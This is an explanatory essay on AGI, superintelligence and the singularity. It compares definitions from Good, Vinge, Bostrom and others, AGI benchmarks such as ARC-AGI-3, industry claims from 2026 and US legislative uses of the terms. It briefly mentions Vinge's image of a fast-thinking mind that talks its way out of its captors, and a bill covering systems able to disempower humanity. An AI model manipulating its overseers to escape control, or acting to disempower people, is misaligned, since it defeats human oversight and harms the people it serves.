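# Would artificial general intelligence be smarter than humans in kind? AGI, superintelligence and the technological singularity

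## The question and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks people can do. Definitions differ on which tasks count, how well the system must do them and which people it must match. Superintelligence (ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is an AI system that greatly exceeds people across virtually all cognitive domains. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical change, usually because of machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict. Popular accounts often conflate these ideas, as though AGI would bring superintelligence and a singularity. Whether it would depends on the size and kind of gap that would open between AGI and people.

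Suppose a machine could do all the mental work a capable person can, such as drafting a contract, planning a building, proving a theorem or calming an angry customer. It might be like a colleague who does familiar work in a fraction of the time. It might amount to a large workforce, because its owners could run thousands of copies. Or it might exceed human understanding as ours exceeds that of chimpanzees, who could watch people build a hospital and never work out what it was for. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd makes a similar distinction in economic terms. He writes that AI with narrower abilities than people remains a tool, whereas a machine that could do almost everything a person does would be more like an addition to the labour pool, or even a new species.

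### Degree and kind

A machine's lead over people is a difference in degree if people could in principle close it with more time, memory, helpers or tools. For example, a spreadsheet adds ten thousand figures in an instant, but a clerk with pencil and paper could get the same total in a couple of days and understand every step. The lead is a difference in kind if no amount of time, helpers or tools would close it, because people cannot form or use the thoughts involved. Similarly, a dog can learn what the leash by the door means, but no amount of training or help from other dogs would let it understand that it has a vet appointment next Tuesday.

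A difference in degree can be large. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually talk his way out. A person thinking at the masters' speed would need more than 2,700 years to match one day of the prisoner's thinking, so in practice the person could never catch up. Given enough time, though, that person could follow every one of the prisoner's thoughts.

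Vinge named this fast-thinking form "weak superhumanity". By "strong superhumanity" he meant something more than a human-equivalent mind at a higher clock speed. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of dog life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. He allowed that the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, and he admitted that he could not say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. The analogy makes it plausible that speed alone will not raise one sort of mind to the level of another. But it is not evidence that there is a further level above humans, who may already have crossed the last threshold that matters. Much of the disagreement about AGI and superintelligence is about whether such a level exists.

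### Where the terms come from

The idea of runaway machine intelligence is older than most of the terms used to discuss it. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He returned to the subject in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the paper that later writers cite, usually with the date 1965. In its opening sentence, he claims that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

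Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His definition covers a machine that surpasses people through speed as well as one that surpasses them by thinking better. He expected computers' pulse rates to reach perhaps a million times the brain's, but still thought an ultraintelligent machine would need to be "ultraparallel", running a great many processes at once.

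"Singularity" comes from mathematics, where it refers to a point at which a quantity becomes infinite, as when a constant is divided by a number approaching zero. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann said accelerating technical progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge later remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge considered the creation of superhuman minds essential to the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) credits Vinge with introducing the term in a 1983 opinion article. Vinge's 1993 paper spread it further. In it he named several routes to superhuman intelligence besides AI, including computer networks, close links between people and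 computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

The term AGI spread in the 2000s. Todd credits the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with introducing it around 2007, as a contrast to "narrow" AI that can do only a small range of tasks, such as playing chess. "General" therefore referred to breadth. Most later definitions also set a level of ability, usually that of humans.

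Academic philosophers were slow to discuss superintelligence. In 2010, Chalmers found that few academics had discussed the singularity, and he listed a 1998 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the exceptions. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) described a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". His 2014 book, also titled *Superintelligence*, divided the idea into the forms that writers still use.

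### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the third chapter of Bostrom's book, gives the example of a better baker, who may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better cakes. These roughly match Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, which are speed, collective and quality.

A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it, so it might work in a virtual setting or through a very small body. Bostrom takes the idea seriously because electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons.

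Collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. Such a group does best at work that its members can split up and do in parallel, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. It has weaknesses that a single fast mind lacks. Its members must spend effort communicating, and ten people looking for the same fact will find it only a little sooner than one. Companies and governments, for example, tend to move more slowly than the people in them. A shop assistant can stop a thief as quickly as anyone else, but the company may have taken months or years to work out the procedures that put the assistant there.

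A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. It could do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing people with other animals, and people who have a certain cognitive ability with people who lack it. In his 2009 essay, he had already called better mental architecture and better learning algorithms "qualitative" advantages. He thought these were harder to predict than gains in speed and memory, and possibly more important.

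If machines can differ from people in kind, the difference will show up as quality superintelligence. But a machine could meet Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence and still be ahead only in degree, because people who cannot do a task in practice might be able to do it with a thousand more years and better instruments.

Writers disagree on whether speed counts as intelligence. Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed, with no other relevant change, is not an increase in intelligence. Bostrom, Vinge and Chalmers could agree on every fact about a machine mind of ordinary human quality that runs a million times faster than a brain, and still classify it differently. It is superintelligent for Bostrom, weakly superhuman for Vinge, and no more intelligent than a person for Chalmers.

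Bostrom distinguishes what a form of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do by first building something else. The forms differ in their direct abilities, but he argues that each could eventually create the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. If he is right, a machine that surpassed people only in speed could still build one that surpassed them in kind. The argument applies only if the first machine can already design minds, which Vinge's dog could not do at any speed.

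### Three meanings of "singularity"

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people conflate several distinct ideas about the singularity. He separated three schools of thought and distinguished a modest core claim from a strong one in each.

Vinge uses "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction, a point where "our models must be discarded". He described science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate honestly and ran into "an opaque wall across the future". Yudkowsky gives the strong version of this claim, that the future after smarter-than-human minds is absolutely unpredictable. His example is that to know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, one must play at its level. The example doesn't support a claim that strong, because a spectator who has no idea of Deep Blue's next move can still be confident that it will beat an amateur. People might likewise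 keep some ability to predict the outcome of a machine's actions even if they can't predict each step.

The singularity in Good's sense is a self-improvement loop in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines. Chalmers treats this intelligence explosion as the core meaning of the word and distinguishes it from a speed explosion. Suppose that designers at the human level need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers, and that they run on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so speed would pass every finite level within four years. Chalmers says the laws of physics rule out infinite speed but may allow a very large increase. The designers get faster but never cleverer, so even a singularity in something close to the mathematical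 sense could leave machines ahead of humans only in degree.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) describes a steady acceleration of technology as a whole. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles about every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. If the century's first decade runs at twice that rate, the next at four times and the last at 1,024 times, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. This figure depends on the doubling, and "progress" has no agreed unit. Kurzweil uses "singularity" for the nearly vertical stretch of this curve, where growth is still finite and there is no mathematical break. He disputes that nothing can be known about what follows, because he thinks people have enough power of abstraction to make meaningful statements about it.

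Any of the three could come true without the others. People might build a mind far smarter than their own and never let it design another. They could not foresee what it would do, even though there would be no self-improvement loop and technology elsewhere would advance at its old pace. A self-improvement loop might run for a few rounds and stall slightly above the human level, with little effect on prediction or on the long-run pace of change. Technology might also keep accelerating for decades through human ideas alone, as von Neumann seems to have imagined. Yudkowsky thought the core claims support one another but the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes both that the future will stay predictable after such AI arrives and that the AI will not speed up the trend.

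The term "singularity" is still ambiguous. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity" and described the change as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. This usage is close to Kurzweil's meaning and far from Vinge's.

The definition of AGI implies none of the three. Parity AGI is AGI that is as capable as people at cognitive work but no better in the quality of its thought. If it also ran at human speed and cost more than a professional's salary, it would be about as predictable as a person, and a laboratory that used it for AI research would gain roughly as much as it does from one more employee. Vinge thought there was "little doubt" that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, they can construct something more intelligent shortly afterwards. That may be correct, but it is a forecast about engineering.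 Chalmers separates three steps: there will be human-level AI, it will lead to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and that will lead to AI far beyond any human. Each step needs its own argument, and he makes each conditional on no disaster, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention getting in the way.

In 2009, Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI fairly quickly, but he described an explosion lasting weeks or hours as one type of scenario, alongside a more gradual transition. Even Kurzweil gives AGI and the singularity different dates. He told Science Friday that in 1999 he had predicted AGI by 2029. His singularity, a merger of people with machines, comes around 2045, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

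Writers who accept all of these definitions still disagree about the gap between human and machine intelligence, and hold four main views. Some expect that machines could come to have thoughts that people can neither form nor follow, just as people have thoughts that chimpanzees cannot. Others, including the physicist David Deutsch, hold that people can already understand anything that any mind can understand, so a machine could surpass them only in capacities such as speed and memory. A third group denies that there is a single scale of intelligence on which a machine could rank above people as a whole. A fourth argues that AGI no smarter than people would be little more than extra human labour, whose effects would depend on how much of it there was and what it cost.

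## What the main definitions of AGI require

Researchers and companies have four main ways of deciding whether a system counts as AGI: by the economic value of the work it can do, by how many kinds of task it can do and how well, by its results on tests of mental ability, or by how efficiently it learns. A system no better than an ordinary office worker at most things would meet some definitions, while others require a range of skills that no single person has.

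The earliest definitions allowed AGI either to match or to exceed human intelligence. Todd dates the term to about 2007, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Early pictures of such a machine included physical work. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. Robotics then lagged behind the rest of computing. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the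 meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, most of the field narrowed the idea to tasks that a person can do at a computer, and more recently to those with economic value.

### Economic value

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify by how much a system must outperform humans, or which humans. A system that did an average accountant's work at average quality, in a tenth of the time, would outperform the accountant in any sense an employer cares about. Parity AGI could therefore qualify if it was fast or cheap enough. Because the definition requires only "most" work, a system could also qualify while failing completely at a large minority of paid work, such as nursing and plumbing. Todd reads the charter more strictly, and thinks a system meets the definition only when people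 would rather hire the AI than a human for almost any job.

If a definition of AGI is based on economically valuable work, its requirements also change as machines improve. When machines do a kind of work cheaply, buyers pay less for it, so the work that keeps its value tends to be work machines cannot do.

For years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The programmer Simon Willison traced the changes in its wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a dispute between the two companies. In December 2024 The Information reported that they had agreed OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100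 billion. In October 2025 the companies added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

The clause seems to have ended on 27 April 2026. In its announcement of an amended agreement, OpenAI (2026) said its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and did not mention AGI. Willison took the phrase to mean that the clause had ended, and The Verge came to the same conclusion.

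The profit test was a workable trigger for a contract, but it did not measure how a machine compared with people. A narrow system that only designed profitable drugs might have passed it, and a machine with every human ability would have failed if its owner gave it away.

### Breadth and level

In a 2023 preprint called *Levels of AGI*, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (how many tasks it can do). The charter does not distinguish between the two, but the preprint makes them the axes of a grid. A chess computer is high on performance and very low on generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the grid, with Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as "virtuoso" narrow systems.

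Morris and colleagues' grid has six levels of performance, starting with level 0, which is no AI. An "emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th and "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To count as general, a system must reach its level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones (those that involve thinking about one's own thinking), such as learning new skills. Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT and Gemini as emerging AGI, and Todd notes that their 2025 update still put no system at the competent level.

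Many writers treat competent AGI as the start of AGI proper. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates this with competent AGI. But Morris and colleagues' grid sets a higher bar, because a competent system must do as well as the median person who has the skill. The median adult cannot translate a Japanese contract at all, so a machine that produced a garbled version would beat the median adult but fall short of the median person who can translate Japanese.

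A system that met the higher standard would match the average tax accountant, translator and chemist. No single human has that range, but a large group of ordinary professionals does. The system's lead over any one of them would therefore be a difference in degree, which a person could close with helpers.

Scientific American points out that Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks, state how many a general system must master or explain how to measure the human level on each. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, likewise finds that their framework sets no single threshold and instead provides a structured space in which to place systems. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five grades of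 generality instead. A system at the fourth grade works across most human cognitive domains, and only a system at the fifth can do every cognitive task that people can.

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, proposed a way to make the missing measurements. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give private tasks for each faculty to the system and to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of the ten because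 it depends partly on hardware, but they want testers to record it separately.

If the ten scores varied independently, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so the real share is higher, but still below half. A machine that is only slightly above the median on every score would therefore meet a standard that most adults don't. It is unknown how far any real machine is from this standard, since Burnell and colleagues drew profiles only for hypothetical systems and found few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition or social cognition.

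### Mental abilities

Psychologists have tried to measure general intelligence in people for more than a century, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly debated it without using that work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) is an exception. It requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and bases its test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups mental abilities by how test results correlate. The theory puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow abilities below those. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory domains and built the test's ten abilities from the rest. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system that scores all 100 counts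 as AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

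The score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero over two years, while the mathematics score rose from four points to ten. GPT-5 earned only three points for speed, which covers reaction times and quick performance of simple mental tasks. This is surprising because many people expect machines to beat humans at speed if at anything.

These results are from 2025, and models have improved since. Todd, writing in early 2026, expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory when run in software that let it act as an agent. He doubted that it would reach 100 per cent on every ability, and suspected that even a perfect score would not be enough for AGI, because the list would leave out some abilities that are hard to test.

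*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is a plain average, so strength in one ability can hide a complete absence of another. GPT-5 would have scored zero if the ten scores had been multiplied together instead. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so the scale could not give a higher mathematics score to GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model that OpenAI credits with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem. A total of 100 would show that a system was at least as capable as a well-educated adult in all ten areas, but not whether or how far it exceeded that level.

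### Learning efficiency

In 2019, the computer scientist François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills on unfamiliar tasks, rather than as a collection of skills, according to *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026). On this view, a student who picks up chess in an afternoon shows more intelligence than a program that plays better after a billion practice games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests that grew out of his work, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

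This definition requires a system to match humans at learning, so a qualifying system might know very little at first. Its knowledge could then quickly exceed a person's. People specialise because they don't live long enough to learn every trade, but the system's owner could make a thousand copies and have each learn a different one.

In Chollet's original test, ARC-AGI, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must produce the grid that completes the pattern. Science News quotes several critics of the test, including Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who said there was "nothing about ARC that's general". Others pointed out that a system with enough computing power might generate many candidate answers and pick the best, which takes little insight.

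ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, is harder to attack in that way. The player enters a small turn-based game with no instructions and has to work out the rules, the goal and a plan. Wasted moves lower the score. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of moves among the players who finished it. Some people solved every game, but not everyone did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. The human baseline therefore reflects successful players, who do better than the average tester.

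At first the best models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two figures come from different harnesses, the software that controls what a model sees, which tools it has and what it remembers. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long and discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The second harness,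 the Provider Adapter, keeps the hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. When OpenAI made these two changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

Memory raised Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, because Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between their Standard harness scores, 62.7 per cent for Astra and 7.8 for Sol, which is still a very large jump.

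The adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, because human players kept their memories between moves, while the Standard harness gives a fairer comparison between models. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. In the adapter runs at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had expected efficiency in moves to keep distinguishing people from machines.

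ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. It had warned from the start that a perfect score would not be proof, because the games are small, their rules never vary and each has a definite goal, unlike most of life. A further objection, based on the definition itself, is that counting moves measures how much experience the system needs inside the game but ignores the experience it had before. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet first. By Bach's standard, Astra learns very slowly and did most of its learning before the test began.

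### Why the first AGI would be superhuman at many tasks

Some definitions of AGI require human-level ability in every area. Machines improve unevenly, so a system that meets such a definition will be far above people at the skills it mastered first, unless progress in a skill tends to stop at the human level. Suppose a system must match people at translation, programming and running a month-long project. It reaches the human level at translation in year one, at programming in year four and at projects in year nine. It qualifies as AGI only in year nine, after its translation has had eight more years to improve.

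Today's systems are uneven in this way. In early 2026, Todd listed them as superhuman at reading and recalling text and expert at coding tasks that take several hours. Almost any person could still beat them at projects lasting more than a few days, finding their way through a visual scene, or dealing with someone trying to cheat them. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks, since current models are superhuman in many respects and lack only generality. They also describe advantages that any digital system would have. A language model can take in several books in seconds, and its owners can copy it along with everything it has learned.

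The argument is strongest for definitions that set a minimum for every ability. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform humans only at "most" economically valuable work, so a system could qualify while still being worse than a child at some things.

It also does little to show whether an AGI would be smarter in kind. A person could read those books in a few weeks, so a machine that reads them in seconds is ahead in degree. A machine could be superhuman on nine tasks in ten and never have a thought that people could not follow. An AGI that exactly equalled people at everything is very unlikely, but parity AGI remains possible if it means an AGI whose quality of thought is no better than ours.

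### One system under four definitions

Suppose a company builds a system that proves theorems better than any mathematician and does other computer work as well as a competent professional. It learns new skills quickly, but every Monday it returns to its original state. Notes from earlier weeks can preserve facts, but not the skills it gained through practice.

Whether the system meets the definition in OpenAI's charter depends on how much paid work relies on long experience. It qualifies if 60 per cent of the value of that work lies in jobs a competent newcomer could do within a week of arriving, such as translating contracts or fixing software faults. It doesn't if employers mostly pay for people who know the clients or have run the same factory for years, and the figure is therefore only 40 per cent. Its brilliance at proving theorems hardly matters, because few employers pay for that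 skill. Under the old financial test in the Microsoft contract, only its capacity to make money would have counted.

On Morris and colleagues' grid, the system is superhuman in the narrow domain of mathematics. Its general level is debatable because it learns new skills, as the framework requires, but then loses them, and there is no agreed list of tasks to settle whether a skill must last. Burnell and colleagues' profile is stricter. It scores learning and memory separately, and long-lasting retention is an ordinary human ability, so the system would probably fall below the median on at least one of the two.

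The system most clearly fails Hendrycks and colleagues' test. Without lasting storage it loses ten points, so it can score at most 90 even if everything else is perfect. It gets the same ten points for mathematics as a well-educated adult would.

A system that can master only skills that take a week or less to learn might score 100 per cent on ARC Prize's test, ARC-AGI-3, because a player can finish one of its games in one sitting. The system would still fail ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which is based on learning efficiency, because it couldn't master an unfamiliar trade that takes a person two years to learn.

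In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) analyses this sort of disagreement mathematically. He argues that a claim to AGI has no definite meaning until the claimant specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, what counts as success and what resources the system may use. He also shows that a very small change in the mix of tasks can mean that a system no longer qualifies as AGI. The move from 60 to 40 per cent in the example is a large change of the same sort, with no change to the machine itself.

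### Has AGI arrived?

The example is close to real systems. Todd wrote in early 2026 that models could not learn from experience that stretched beyond about a week of context, and he concluded that AGI had not arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had already argued in a 2023 essay that AGI came with the language models of the time, which could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The claim that AGI was here also appeared in a 2026 comment in *Nature*. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. On that view, AGI need not be as good as people at anything in particular, so we can't infer anything about the gap from its arrival.

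The dispute grew on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, who quotes this exchange from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, thinks AGI has become a marketing term.

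Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said more bluntly that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither he nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The evidence on OpenAI's own economic definition was mixed. The Next Web reported that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, found Astra better than its predecessor at long knowledge-work tasks but worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

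Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks AGI is close but has not arrived. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, from October 2026, reports that he expects it within two or three years, down from his December 2025 estimate of five to ten. In April he had named continual learning, memory and more reliable reasoning among the problems still to solve. The invented theorem-prover fails at learning and memory, so Hassabis would presumably not count it as AGI either.

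A newer model has narrowed the disagreement without ending it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on the site One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick uses a modest definition of AGI, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that one can do with a computer. He asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, settled on a newsletter about forthcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. This does not show that anyone will pay for the newsletter. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He finds the gaps harder to describe than before because they are no longer simple errors.

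Yann LeCun and co-authors would drop the term AGI. Goertzel, who helped to popularise it, still uses it and considers the human level "an arbitrary point" on the way to something higher. He told Musser that Astra gets his work done faster but does nothing he could not do on his own, and that it lacks a creative spark. If he is right, Astra is faster than he is but not otherwise more capable. But he was judging it on work he already knows how to do, where a difference in kind would be least likely to show.

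## What superintelligence means and what counts as smarter than humanity

Superintelligence means greatly exceeding people across virtually all cognitive domains, but definitions differ on which people. The comparison group could be the median person, the best person in each field, a large organisation, or all of humanity with its tools. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, describes AGI as matching human performance at all tasks and superintelligence as going far beyond it. His description would fit several of these comparison groups.

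How capable a machine must be to count as smarter than humans depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. Consider designing a new passenger aircraft. The median person cannot design any part of one, so a machine could beat the median person and still produce an aircraft that couldn't fly. To beat the best person in each field, it would have to design a better wing than the best aerodynamicist and a better engine than the best engine designer. To beat an aircraft manufacturer, it would have to outdo thousands of specialists who coordinate on a single design that no individual could complete in a lifetime. To beat humanity as a whole, it would have to outdo all the engineers on Earth combined, using all their computers and wind tunnels.

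### The loosest uses, in US law and politics

In US federal documents, the label "Super Intelligence" doesn't indicate how a system compares with people. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order's stated reason, in the full text published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, is that today's systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. But for now the new term has the meaning that federal law already gives "artificial intelligence". That definition, in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. Spam filters and software that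 suggests films both meet it.

A narrower definition may follow. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send him draft legislation with a definition that reflects the capabilities of today's most advanced systems. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), that the order does not say whether the draft will be public and that only Congress can change the statute. No draft seems to have appeared. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) and a later commentary by a free-speech group, FIRE's *Can Trump force Americans to call AI ‘super intelligence’?*, both discuss Trump's claim that the Securities and Exchange Commission will soon make the term mandatory. Neither mentions a proposed definition. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos called the new name "just marketing",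 according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*

Six days before Trump signed the order, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that two members of Congress were trying to ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, applies the word to any system that equals or surpasses humans at a wide variety of cognitive tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It does not specify which humans, and the system need only match them, so parity AGI would count as superintelligence, and a court might decide that some current models do too. The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however intelligent it is in other ways. The proposed penalties include up to 20 years in prison, so a developer would need to know which humans the system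 must match.

### The best person in each field

In 2009 Bostrom compared superintelligence with the best human brains in every significant domain, while his 2014 book compares it simply with "humans" in "virtually all" domains of interest. The earlier definition sets a clearer bar, but it compares the machine with brains alone. The 2009 essay also says that notepads, spreadsheets and visualisation software can raise a person's effective intelligence, and that scientific journals and peer review can raise people's collective intelligence. A machine that outperformed any unaided brain might still do worse than a laboratory that had all of these.

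Bostrom wrote that superintelligence would be the last invention people ever needed to make because, by definition, it would be much better at inventing than we are. That conclusion requires a machine that outdoes humanity as a whole, or a great many copies of one that outdoes individuals. Suppose the best inventor produces as much as a hundred ordinary ones, and a machine produces as much as ten of the best. A million ordinary inventors would still produce a thousand times as much as that one machine, so people would have good reason to go on inventing. Bostrom did, however, expect such machines to be easy to copy.

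Other writers set nearly the same bar without calling it superintelligence. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says "powerful AI" must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming and writing. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* uses "full" AGI for a system that matches or exceeds top experts on essentially all cognitive tasks, a range that only a large group of such experts would have between them. It reserves "superintelligence" for anything beyond full AGI.

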